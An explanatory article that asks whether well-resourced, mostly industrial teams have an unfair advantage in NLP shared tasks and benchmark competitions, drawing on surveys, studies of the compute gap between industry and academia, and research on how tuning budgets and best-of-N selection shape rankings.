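# Whether well-resourced industry groups have an unfair advantage in shared tasks and benchmark competitions

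## Shared tasks and what an unfair advantage in one would be

A shared task is a competition in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score every system on the same test by the same measure. The format is especially common in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, where it dates back to speech-processing evaluations that began in the United States in 1987. Teams enter to compare methods, but also because a high place brings public credit and helps persuade funders, as Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*. Entry is usually open to anyone, so a single researcher with one machine can be ranked against an industrial group with a computing cluster and a dozen engineers. Many researchers think this is unfair. Whether they are right depends on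 how the competition works and what they mean by "unfair".

Most shared tasks end in a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their score on one benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Other leaderboards have no closing date and accept new entries for years.

### From the training data to the ranking

A recent example is Task 9 of SemEval-2026, part of a yearly series of shared tasks on the meaning of text. Teams had to detect polarisation, roughly hostility between social or political groups, in online posts in 22 languages. Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues collected 110,656 labelled texts and split them into 73,681 for training, 3,687 for development and 33,288 for the test (*SemEval-2026 Task 9*, 2026). According to POLAR Shared Task's *Important Dates and Task Phases* (2026), the training texts came out on 10 September 2025, which left teams four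 months to build their systems.

Much of the work in such a period consists of tuning trials. In each trial, a team trains a method with one choice of settings and scores it on the development data. The team then changes a setting and trains again. Each participant could submit up to 999 sets of development answers to the scoring website. The 533 participants in the largest subtask submitted 5,764 sets, about eleven each, so the limit can hardly have held many back. A team is likely to run out of money or time for training runs long before it reaches that limit.

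The evaluation ran from 10 January to 1 February 2026. Teams could submit answers for the test texts up to five times (the timetable had listed three), but only the last submission counted, and the organisers closed the leaderboard during these weeks. These two rules make best-of-N selection harder, which is the practice of making N versions of a system and reporting only the highest-scoring one. This practice raises the reported score even when the versions differ only by chance. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that organisers first allow many submissions with visible scores, then a single final submission on fresh data.

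To appear in the official ranking, a team also had to submit a paper describing its system. Of the 79 teams that took part in the first subtask, 56 appear in the results. A University of Tokyo laboratory came first in 8 of that subtask's 22 languages, more than any other team. It used a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and software that reduces the memory needed to train it. Gemma 3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Such models let a small laboratory build on training that a large company has already paid for.

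### What entrants hand in

Such a ranking depends on a hidden test set, in which the organisers keep the answers, and sometimes the questions too, from entrants. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a contest on detecting false output from models that handle images and text, where entrants received about 4,800 test samples without the labels. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes a stricter contest, whose organisers took their questions from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, accepted entries until the day the human contest started, and let no participant see the problems.

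Such strictness requires code submission, in which entrants send a program that the organisers run, rather than result submission, in which entrants compute the answers on their own machines and send them in. Hanbury, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation-as-a-Service*, attribute the popularity of result submission to how little work it gives organisers. However, nobody can reproduce the runs, and organisers have to release the test questions before the contest is over. Code submission is still well established. For example, PAN's *Shared Tasks*, a series on the forensic analysis of text, had a software deadline of 7 May 2026.

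Whether organisers collect results or programs affects how far they can equalise compute, the amount of calculation a system uses while it learns (training compute) or while it answers (inference compute). Organisers who collect only results control neither kind, while those who collect programs can give each one the same machine and the same time, which Escalante and colleagues count as a gain in fairness. But large models have become too expensive to train on an organiser's platform, so entrants train them elsewhere and submit the finished model, and only inference compute is equal. A tight limit can also keep entrants from using their normal methods, and the contest then no longer shows how good the best systems are.

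### Open and closed tasks

Organisers have long written rules about data too. In NLP, a task is usually called closed if entrants may use only the organisers' data and open if they may add their own. Some organisers run both as tracks, which are divisions of one competition with separate rankings and their own rules on data, model size or tools. Constrained tracks, familiar from the machine translation conference WMT, limit some of what entrants may use, while unconstrained tracks do not. Organisers can also divide entrants into categories. ALTA's *Language Technology Programming Competition 2025* (2025) put student teams in one category and everyone else in another, with no limit on team size or resources in either.

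Closed tasks were meant to make competition fairer by restricting the data entrants could use. *Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016 and found that organisers were giving up closed tasks. The reason is that a system's score depends on ready-made components built from outside text, as well as on training data. Banning those components prevents entrants from using current methods, but permitting them means the task is not really closed. Restricting data also does not limit computing power. The paper's extreme case is a 2013 entry to WMT whose builders raised their score by about 0.8% using one terabyte of working memory, which other teams probably did not have. Those builders worked at the University of Edinburgh, so the well-resourced team is not always from industry.

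More recently, some organisers have limited the model instead. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a contest that admitted only open-source models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so that entries would not depend solely on prompting the largest commercial models. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a contest on detecting false output from language models, the cap was also 13 billion, to keep computing conditions comparable. Entrants could train on outside data but were asked to disclose it. A size cap limits the model a team enters but not the work behind it, so unless another rule forbids it, a team can still train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation.

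### What researchers said in 2017

Parra Escartín and colleagues (2017) listed an "unequal playing field" among the risks of shared tasks and announced a survey, which ran online from 4 April to 30 June 2017. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Of the 175 people who answered, eight did not know what a shared task was, which left 167 for the analysis. Of those, 138 had taken part in a shared task to some degree and 65 had organised one.

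One statement put to respondents was "I think that well-resourced research groups have an unfair advantage in shared tasks", with a note that resources meant people and computing power. Eighty-one percent agreed, almost half of them strongly. In their comments, respondents attributed the advantage to computing power, human labour, time and access to data.

More computing power allows larger models and more tuning trials, and some respondents complained elsewhere in the survey that tasks with huge datasets shut out teams without it. Data access favours a company with years of its own users' text. The advantage in time is less clear because every team faces the same deadline, but paid staff can work full-time on the task while a doctoral student fits it around a thesis. Respondents split about evenly on a separate question about whether the time allowed for training was too tight.

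The machine learning researcher Frank Hutter, who has both entered and organised challenges, writes in a passage reproduced by Escalante and colleagues that among several skilled teams "the one with the most manpower and engineering drive often wins". AI agents may be changing this. The organisers of *Agent in the Loop*, a Webis shared task announced in October 2026, observe that agents let a single researcher explore the possible solutions to a task far more systematically than before. That would help small teams, but agents also use inference compute, so part of an advantage in staff could become an advantage in budget.

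The dissenters had two main arguments. Some found it useful to compare research systems with commercial ones, which a separate ranking would make harder. Two people who had ticked "disagree" explained that they in fact agreed, but thought "unfair" was the wrong word because a shared task is not a competition. Webis quotes Donna Harman expressing a similar view in 1992, when she described the first Text Retrieval Conference as "a friendly evaluation forum" whose importance was not to show any system to be superior. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of work, still treats the shared task as a research instrument that forces a young field to settle its definitions. However, organisers publish rankings, and teams cite them to funders.

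The 81% figure should be treated with caution. The questionnaire was shared through mailing lists and social media, and respondents chose whether to take part, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The four-point scale had labels only at the ends and no midpoint, so anyone without a view had to lean one way. Parra Escartín and colleagues concede that a "not sure" option would have helped for some of the other questions. The statement was also leading, because it supplied the word "unfair" and combined two claims, that rich groups have an advantage and that the advantage is unfair. Respondents who accepted only the first claim had no suitable answer. The answers are also opinions, given before large language models became the normal starting point for an entry. They show that the worry was common among people who knew shared tasks well, but not that resources decided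 any particular result.

Measured outcomes from about the same years point the same way. Nissim and colleagues turned each team's place into a number between 0 for first and 1 for last:

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

A team that places third among eleven scores 2/10, or 0.2, because two of the ten other teams finished ahead of it. The 732 teams without a company member averaged 0.52, the 85 that mixed company and other members averaged 0.22, and the 93 made up only of company staff averaged 0.23. In a field of eleven, that is roughly sixth place for the teams without a company member and third for the rest.

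This is a large gap, but it does not show that resources caused it. Companies may enter only the tasks closest to their products. They may also withdraw when they expect to do badly, which would raise their average, and Nissim and colleagues could not count withdrawals.

They rank progress in the field above a fair contest and think some inequality can't be fixed, so they don't recommend that organisers equalise the teams. Instead, they propose a main "public track", in which entrants may use whatever they like provided that others can freely obtain it afterwards, and a secondary "proprietary track" for teams that cannot share. A richer team might still win the public track, but everyone could start from its system the following year. Parra Escartín and colleagues (2017) lean more towards equalising the teams and suggest fixing the conditions of training and testing in advance.

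### Three questions in one word

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "unfair", which runs together three questions:

- Do resources change the ranking?
- Did somebody break the rules, or did the organisers apply them unequally?
- Does the ranking tell readers what they take it to say?

The four factors in the survey comments all concern whether resources change the ranking. The objection that a shared task is not a competition concerns how people interpret the result. The survey comments on this statement contain very little about broken rules, and Parra Escartín and colleagues reported in 2017 that there were no known issues of mistrust in NLP shared tasks up to then.

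The answers can differ, as a hypothetical case shows. Two teams enter a closed task on sorting news articles by topic. Team A is a pair of doctoral students with one graphics card, and Team B is a company group with a cluster. Both happen to choose the same method and the same open-weight model. The rules don't limit the number of tuning trials. Team A has enough compute for 10 trials and scores 83%, while Team B runs 1,000 and scores 85%.

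Luck aside, resources changed this ranking, because nothing else differed between the teams. But nobody broke a rule, and the organisers treated both teams alike. Whether the ranking misleads depends on who reads it. A newspaper looking for the better finished system can rely on it, but a researcher would be wrong to infer that Team B has the better method, since the methods are identical.

Now suppose an organiser had secretly given the two students the test answers, and they had won. This would plainly be cheating, and it would benefit the poorer team and mislead both the newspaper and the researcher.

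A milder change would keep the scores the same but have each team report its number of trials in its system paper, 1,000 for Team B and 10 for Team A. The students would still lose for the same reason, but the researcher would have grounds to doubt that the method made the difference. The suggestions that Parra Escartín and colleagues collected in 2017 included a similar requirement, that system descriptions detail the human and computing resources used.

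## How large the gap between industry and academia is, and whether it shows in results

Companies have far more computing power than universities and hold most of the top benchmark scores. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites a count in which industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, in areas such as image recognition, machine translation and robotics, a company or a company-university partnership had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. In sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text), universities led on their own 77% of the time until 2017, but did not lead at all from 2020.

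Computing power may well account for those scores, but the two trends don't prove it, because companies also hire many of the best researchers and choose which benchmarks to work on.

### Who trains the largest models

The trend has continued since 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities jointly made 5, other organisations made 2, and a university made 1. The models that took the most compute to train also came from companies.

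The counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, and its definition of "notable" favours companies. A university's model might qualify by advancing the state of the art or by collecting more than 5,000 citations. But a model can also qualify by having more than a million monthly users, or by costing more than $1 million to train (or more than 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is higher). Few universities could meet either of the last two conditions, so part of the 87-to-1 ratio comes from the definition.

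An older analysis, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), avoids most of this problem by leaving out models that were notable only because they were widely used or deployed. Among the quarter of the remaining models that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories' share fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s, while company-only teams made about 81% in 2022. The gap therefore exists even without the excluded models, though the definition exaggerates it.

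No university can match what the largest AI companies now spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of its models. Most of the rest went on research and experiments, so the cost of a model's final training run greatly understates the cost of developing it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

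However, most companies spend far less on research compute than OpenAI. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million, about one thirty-fifth of what OpenAI spent, and it is still a large AI company by most standards. Statistics about "industry" group both companies with start-ups that own only a few machines.

### What most researchers have

Most entrants in a shared task don't train a large model from scratch, so surveys of ordinary researchers are a better guide to their rivals' resources than OpenAI's spending. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) describes one such survey, which a working group of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional society for NLP, ran from 12 to 29 July 2021. The group emailed the society's members and advertised on Twitter. Of the 312 people who answered, about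 73% were students or academics and 25% worked in industry.

In the survey, 229 respondents reported how many GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI) they could use. Of these, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than 100 each, including one with 3,000, and together those fifteen had access to 85.6% of all the GPUs reported.

Researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than academics or researchers at small companies. Lee and colleagues compared students, postdocs, academic group leaders, staff of small companies and staff of large ones. A test across all five groups found a significant difference, but no single pair differed significantly. The pair closest to significance was large-company staff and academic group leaders. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, and the threshold was 0.5% because there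 were ten pairs to compare. They found no evidence that industry in general has much more compute than academia, only that a few individuals have an enormous amount.

This does not show that the two sectors are equal. The pairwise tests compare averages, and a single person with 3,000 GPUs makes an average so unstable that a real difference can easily go undetected. Counting GPUs also treats old and new chips as the same, although a new one may be many times faster.

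Studies that measure hardware power find a clearer gap. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best academic teams, but some had no more than a typical university group. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measured hardware power by multiplying the number of GPUs in each paper's largest set-up by the chip's top speed. Papers with industry authors had more powerful set-ups, even after the study adjusted for year, conference and topic.

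Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a more mixed picture in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, which covers papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that other researchers can adapt to many tasks). The median number of GPUs was four, and there was no strong link between the amount of hardware and whether the senior author worked at a university or a company. But companies dominated the group with the most computing power. University researchers seem to have gained little ground since 2021. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget to rent more.

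Together, these studies suggest that a typical company researcher has somewhat better equipment than a typical academic, and that a minority of company researchers have vastly better equipment. A contest may therefore be fairly even unless someone from that minority enters.

Lee and colleagues also asked what respondents had been unable to do for lack of compute. In the previous year, 57.4% had been unable to run experiments important to a project. About a third (34.3%) often or always lacked the resources to reproduce an earlier result, and here the survey did find a significant difference between students and large-company staff. Reviewers had asked 30.1% of respondents for experiments they lacked the resources to run.

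Respondents were divided on whether more compute would have made their work more successful, for example by getting a paper accepted. About 34% thought so often or always, another 34% sometimes, and 31% rarely or never. Staff of small companies reported having few GPUs but had the least trouble running their experiments, perhaps because they pick problems that fit their equipment. A lack of compute hurts most when someone else chooses the problem, as the organisers do in a shared task. Some respondents asked for more shared tasks with limited resources.

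### Whether industry papers bring larger improvements

If better resources produce better results, papers from companies should beat earlier records by a wider margin than academic papers do. Aitken and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 100 of the 829 main papers at EMNLP 2022, another leading NLP conference. They labelled a paper as industry if even one author worked for a company, because the whole team could then probably use the company's resources. The sample contained 44 industry papers, 50 academic papers and 6 from non-profit organisations.

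They then counted claims to have beaten the best earlier result. Industry papers made 16 claims of the best score ever on a benchmark, and academic papers made 18. For claims of the best score under a restriction, such as training on only a few examples, the numbers were 17 and 18. Academics were therefore about as likely as industry teams to publish a new record.

To compare the size of the improvements, Aitken and colleagues calculated a relative gain for each score:

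relative gain = (new score − old score) / old score

The average percentage improvement from industry was more than twice that from academia, both for all-time bests and for results under a restriction. Improvement was averaged within each dataset and then across the datasets in a paper, excluding three extreme papers with gains above 2,000%. When measured in points instead, the two groups' improvements were nearly identical.

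The difference comes from the starting scores. Suppose one team raises a score from 10 to 15 out of 100 and another from 80 to 85. Both gain 5 points, but the relative gain is 50% for the first team and about 6% for the second. Aitken and colleagues suggest that industry prefers newer tasks with low earlier scores, or is better at them, while academics stay with established benchmarks.

Relative gain may not be the right measure. In the same example, the first team gains 5 of the 90 points it was missing, or about 6%, while the second gains 5 of 20, or 25%. By that measure, the second team achieved more. The study therefore does not firmly support the idea that industry papers make larger advances, because the answer depends on how one measures an advance.

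The averages are also based on few papers. One industry paper on a multilingual model reported a gain of 255%. Its group included at most 17 industry papers, so it alone adds at least 15 percentage points to their average. At the other extreme, an academic paper claimed a record although its scores averaged 18.8% below the previous best.

The size of the gap also depends on how papers are labelled. When Aitken and colleagues relabelled each paper by where most of its authors worked, the number of industry papers fell from 44 to 23, and the overall pattern held but weakened. Of the 16 industry claims of an all-time best, 11 moved to academia because company staff were not the majority on those teams.

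A more basic limit for anyone interested in competitions is that the study covers only published papers. A paper that fails to beat the earlier best is less likely to be published, so the study mostly leaves out teams that tried and lost. Shared task rankings include those teams, and the earlier averages for 2014 to 2016 showed that teams with company members did place higher.

### Other reasons why companies lead

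The simplest alternative explanation is that companies enter more often. If companies submit nine out of ten entries to a benchmark, they will lead about 90% of the time even if every entry has an equal chance of winning. The 91% figure since 2020 counts only leaders, so it cannot rule this out. Academics still write most AI papers (68.1% in 2024, against 11.5% from industry, according to Stanford HAI), but those shares don't show how many academics competed on those 20 benchmarks.

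Many academics may have stopped competing on problems that need a lot of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues compared 25 areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021 and found that the share of papers by purely academic teams fell most in the areas where mentions of compute grew most. If universities leave these problems to companies, companies will lead on them largely because few academic teams are competing. Unequal resources would still be the underlying cause, but through their effect on who enters. Equalising compute among the remaining entrants would therefore not help the teams that had already left.

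Companies also hire people who might have won anyway. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. The number of AI professors companies hired away each year grew eightfold from 2006. When a strong researcher joins a company and wins a contest, the win counts for industry even if the researcher would have won at a university. Hiring strong researchers is still an advantage in resources, in the 2017 opinion survey's sense, but it weakens the narrower claim that compute decides who wins.

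Between June and August 2016, Work (2016) interviewed 12 machine learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain about academia and industry for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*. The interviewees moved easily between universities and companies, and two were on loan from one to the other. One said that companies had data and computing infrastructure "on a scale that you just can't build in academia". An academic envied companies for their research engineers, whose help would leave more time for reading and research.

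Other interviewees in industry played down the advantage, arguing that a finding only counts once it holds up on public benchmarks. Holding up on a public benchmark is a good reason to trust a finding, but groups that take the same test can still have unequal resources to prepare for it. The study recruited interviewees through one another's recommendations and did not treat them as representative, so it is useful for the arguments it records but cannot show how common they were.

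Collaborations between companies and universities further complicate the comparison. The 91% figure includes them, so academics contributed a great deal to some of those leading models. Mixed teams also did well in the shared tasks of 2014 to 2016, perhaps because the company's compute helped the academics or because companies choose partners who are already strong. Datasets also classify mixed teams differently. Aitken and colleagues count a paper with one company author among ten as industry. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so it would probably count the same team as academic.

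All of these explanations suggest that the effect of compute is smaller than it looks, but the use of pre-trained models suggests that it is larger. Of the 50 academic papers in the sample from EMNLP 2022, 43 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning a model already trained on a large amount of general data. Companies made nearly all such models. A university team's success with one, like the University of Tokyo laboratory's at SemEval-2026, still counts as an academic result. So a close result between a university and a company does not show that compute is unimportant, because both may have started from the same expensive model.

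More powerful hardware is only weakly linked to citations. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all the hardware power in a given year but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in hardware power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank, and knowing the hardware hardly improved predictions of that rank. But citations depend on new ideas, useful datasets and good timing, while leaderboard rank depends only on the score, so compute could easily matter more for scores.

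### What it would take to separate these explanations

A study would need a list of every team that entered a contest, including those that withdrew. For each team it would need the compute used in all its experiments, the hours of work, the data and the starting model. Published papers don't contain all of this. Hao and colleagues found that only 16.5% of papers on foundation models gave the number of GPUs. For 140 papers they could compare the published number with what the first author told them, and in 65 cases the author had used more than the paper reported. Organisers would have to collect the figures themselves, ideally from computer logs.

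With such records, a researcher could compare teams that entered the same task with the same starting model. But teams with more compute may also be more skilled, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of compute. To account for skill, the researcher could follow people as they move between universities and companies and see whether their results change. However, people often change jobs just after a success and change topics when they do, which could also affect their results.

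A randomised experiment would be more convincing. The organisers of a task with 40 university teams could choose 20 at random and give them as much compute as the company teams have. The two halves would be about equally skilled on average, so any difference in their scores beyond chance would come from the compute. If, for example, the unaided teams averaged 82 points, the aided teams 86 and the company teams 88, compute would explain about four of the six points between the unaided teams and the companies, and everything else, such as staff, data and skill, would explain the other two. The organisers would need to repeat this over several tasks, since scores vary by chance.

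Even then, the teams that won compute might not be able to use it. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running a large cluster takes dedicated engineers, whom universities often lack. A lottery for compute alone could therefore show a small effect where compute and engineers together would have had a large one. To test for this, the organisers would have to give some teams compute, some an engineer, some both and some neither. This would be affordable if teams were adapting an existing model, but not if they were training the largest models from scratch.

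## How the number of tuning trials decides which method wins

In the hypothetical contest on sorting news articles, both teams used the same method, and the team with 1,000 tuning trials beat the team with 10. Every training method has settings, called hyperparameters, that the team must choose before training starts. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Nobody can calculate the best values in advance, so the more settings a team tries, the higher its best development score tends to be.

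### The expected best score

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived a formula for how fast the best score rises. Let V be the score of one trial with randomly chosen settings, and suppose a team runs n such trials independently. The best score is at most v only if every trial scores at most v. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance of this is P(V ≤ v)^n. In the same way, the chance that the best score is below v is P(V < v)^n. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v. To get the average best score, multiply this chance by v and add up the results for all possible scores:

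expected best of n trials = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

Suppose method A always scores 80, while method B scores 70, 76, 78 or 84 with equal chance. After two trials of B, the chance that the best score is 70 is (1/4)², or 1/16. For 76 it is (2/4)² − (1/4)², or 3/16, and the same calculation gives 5/16 for 78 and 7/16 for 84. B's expected best score is (70×1 + 76×3 + 78×5 + 84×7) / 16 = 79.75.

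| Trials | Method A | Method B, expected best | Chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 77 | 25% |
| 2 | 80 | 79.75 | 44% |
| 3 | 80 | 81.1 | 58% |
| 4 | 80 | 82.0 | 68% |
| 10 | 80 | 83.7 | 94% |

A team that can run only one or two trials will on average find A better, while a team that can run three or more will find B better, and neither has made a mistake. Even with three trials each, two careful teams could easily disagree, because B still loses 42% of the time.

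The gains from extra trials also shrink, and after ten, B is so close to its ceiling of 84 that another thousand would add almost nothing. A large number of trials helps most when good settings are rare. If only one setting in a hundred reached 84, a team with 10 trials would have about a 10% chance of finding one, while a team with 1,000 would almost certainly succeed.

A high score can come from luck as well as good settings. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order, so the same settings give a different score each time. Suppose a method's scores vary around 80 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 10 runs will average about 81.5, the best of 100 about 82.5 and the best of 1,000 about 83.2, even though the method hasn't changed. This purely statistical effect of best-of-N selection also helps a company that tests many private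 variants of a model and publishes only one.

Some of this gain disappears on new test questions, because a model can do well on the particular development questions by chance. But a lucky start can also produce a better model. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes 2,100 training runs of the language model BERT on four tasks, varying only the random starting point and data order. The best runs scored substantially higher than earlier published results. A team that submits such a model deserves its place on the leaderboard, but the score isn't evidence that the team's method is better.

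### Early studies

The first large studies of this effect re-tuned methods that other researchers had already compared. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested the LSTM, a 1997 design for language models, against the newer Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. Automatic tuning software chose the settings for all three, using about 1,500 trials for a typical model.

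They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a standard collection of news text, the best earlier LSTM in their comparison had scored 69.0, the highway network 65.4 and NAS 62.4. After re-tuning, with 24 million parameters each, the LSTM, the oldest design, came first with 58.3, followed by NAS with 59.7 and the highway network with 62.2. The LSTM also won on a second dataset and tied with the highway network on a third.

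Re-tuning helped the LSTM far more than the highway network. Melis and colleagues think this is most likely because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it carefully, which they call "nearly unavoidable" when developing a model, though they can't rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. They also retrained their best models from new random starts and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was too large to be chance. All three worked at DeepMind (Blunsom was also at the University of Oxford), which had the computing power for a check that few universities could have afforded. The check showed that earlier comparisons had underrated an old method that anyone could use.

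In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images by training two networks against each other. They tested each version with 100 random settings on each of four image datasets, and later with 50 more from narrower ranges. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single GPU. They resampled the 100 results to estimate the best score a team could expect from fewer trials. A "bad" version with many trials could beat a "good" one with few, and when trials were few, no comparison between versions was statistically reliable.

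Lucic and colleagues conclude that most GANs can reach similar scores with enough tuning, but their results only partly support this. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the GANs' best scores ranged from 30.0 to 65.6, where lower is better. However, the GAN that came first on faces came last of the seven on handwritten digits, so none was best on every dataset.

Dodge and colleagues applied their formula to a task that sorts film reviews into five grades. They ran 50 random trials of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and 50 of a neural network. The network had the lower expected score with fewer than 10 trials but overtook logistic regression with more. The best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, so readers who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the network was better and not learn that it needs more tuning.

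"Show Your Work" (Dodge et al., 2019) estimated how much tuning lay behind published results. Matching the reported score of BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, took 55 random trials and 18 days on a GPU. In a comparison of four models on science questions, the simplest needed 2 trials to match its published score, while the model that the original paper proposed needed 20. Which model scored best depended on the number of trials. Readers could seldom check this, because only 10% of 50 randomly chosen papers from the 2018 EMNLP conference gave that number.

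### Unequal tuning today

Newer designs have since replaced LSTMs and GANs for most purposes, but researchers still compare well-tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones. A clear recent example is research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one.

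Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers equally carefully in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until no change did. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data, then used the pattern to predict good settings for their largest models, which had 1.2 billion parameters. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at the largest size the best speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

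Much of the claimed speedup came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A new optimizer could therefore have appeared twice as fast as AdamW just because its inventors had tuned it but not AdamW. Using identical settings for both doesn't solve this, since even similar optimizers work best with quite different values.

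Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, then questioned whether the rivals' advantage shrinks in larger models. They suspected that the rivals' settings had been wrong for those models, so they worked out how each setting should change as a model grows. With these rules, the optimizer Muon and two relatives stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the settings were scaled badly. They point out that a 2% change in a language model's error can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated compute needed to reach it, so a small tuning mistake can hide or create a large speed-up.

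Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured an advantage of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But a modified version that holds the overall size of the model's weights constant kept an advantage of 20–30%. So careful groups still disagree about how much faster Muon is in models of about a billion parameters. Thorough tuning of much larger models is too expensive for almost everyone, and Wen, Dang and colleagues chose the settings for their 8-billion-parameter comparison by hand.

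Muon's results also worsen more than AdamW's when trials are scarce. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings for each optimizer on two small language models and two small image models, then calculated how much worse a team would do, on average, if it could try only some of them. With one random setting, training error was 13.7% above the best of the 23 for Muon and 7.5% above it for AdamW. With five settings, the gaps were 1.7% and 0.4%.

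On the language models, Muon's advantage with equal data was only 3.3% and 4.5%. If the averages hold for those models, a team with one tuning trial would probably have ranked AdamW first, and a team with five would have ranked Muon first.

The same problem affects the cheaper kinds of training that shared-task teams are more likely to do. One of these, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adapts an existing model to a task by training a small number of added parameters. Researchers have proposed many improved versions, some with very large reported gains. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on such versions and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank (the number that controls how many parameters LoRA adds).

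*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that plain LoRA and nine improved versions all finished within 1–2% of each other when properly tuned. Their best learning rates differed by as much as a factor of ten, so an experiment with one fixed rate could make almost any version look best. On a test of school mathematics problems, for example, a version called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% at a very low learning rate, while plain LoRA scored 52.8%. Across all the rates tested, however, plain LoRA had a higher best score than most of the other versions.

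If a fashionable method's advantage comes mainly from tuning, a small team may do as well by using its few trials to tune the learning rate of a simple method.

### A contest with a fixed tuning budget

AlgoPerf is a competition for training algorithms in which the organisers control the tuning. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), by researchers working with MLCommons, an engineering consortium, describes its design. Entrants submit code, and the organisers run every entry on identical machines and measure how long it takes to train several standard models to a target quality. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which received 18 entries from 10 teams.

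The competition had two tracks. In the external-tuning track, each entrant submitted one range of settings for all the training tasks. The organisers drew five settings from the range and counted the fastest successful run. They repeated this five times with different random starts and took the median, so that one lucky run could not decide the result. In the self-tuning track, entrants got no extra trials, and any time their program spent adjusting its own settings counted as training time.

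The winner of the external-tuning track, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster than the organisers' baseline. The winner of the self-tuning track, Schedule-Free AdamW, trained about 8% faster than that track's baseline. It would have come eighth in the external-tuning track without the extra trials.

Equal tuning took the organisers a lot of computing time. Scoring took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, or nearly 394,000 GPU-hours. This was feasible partly because the entries trained fairly small models. Few organisers of language tasks could do the same for every team.

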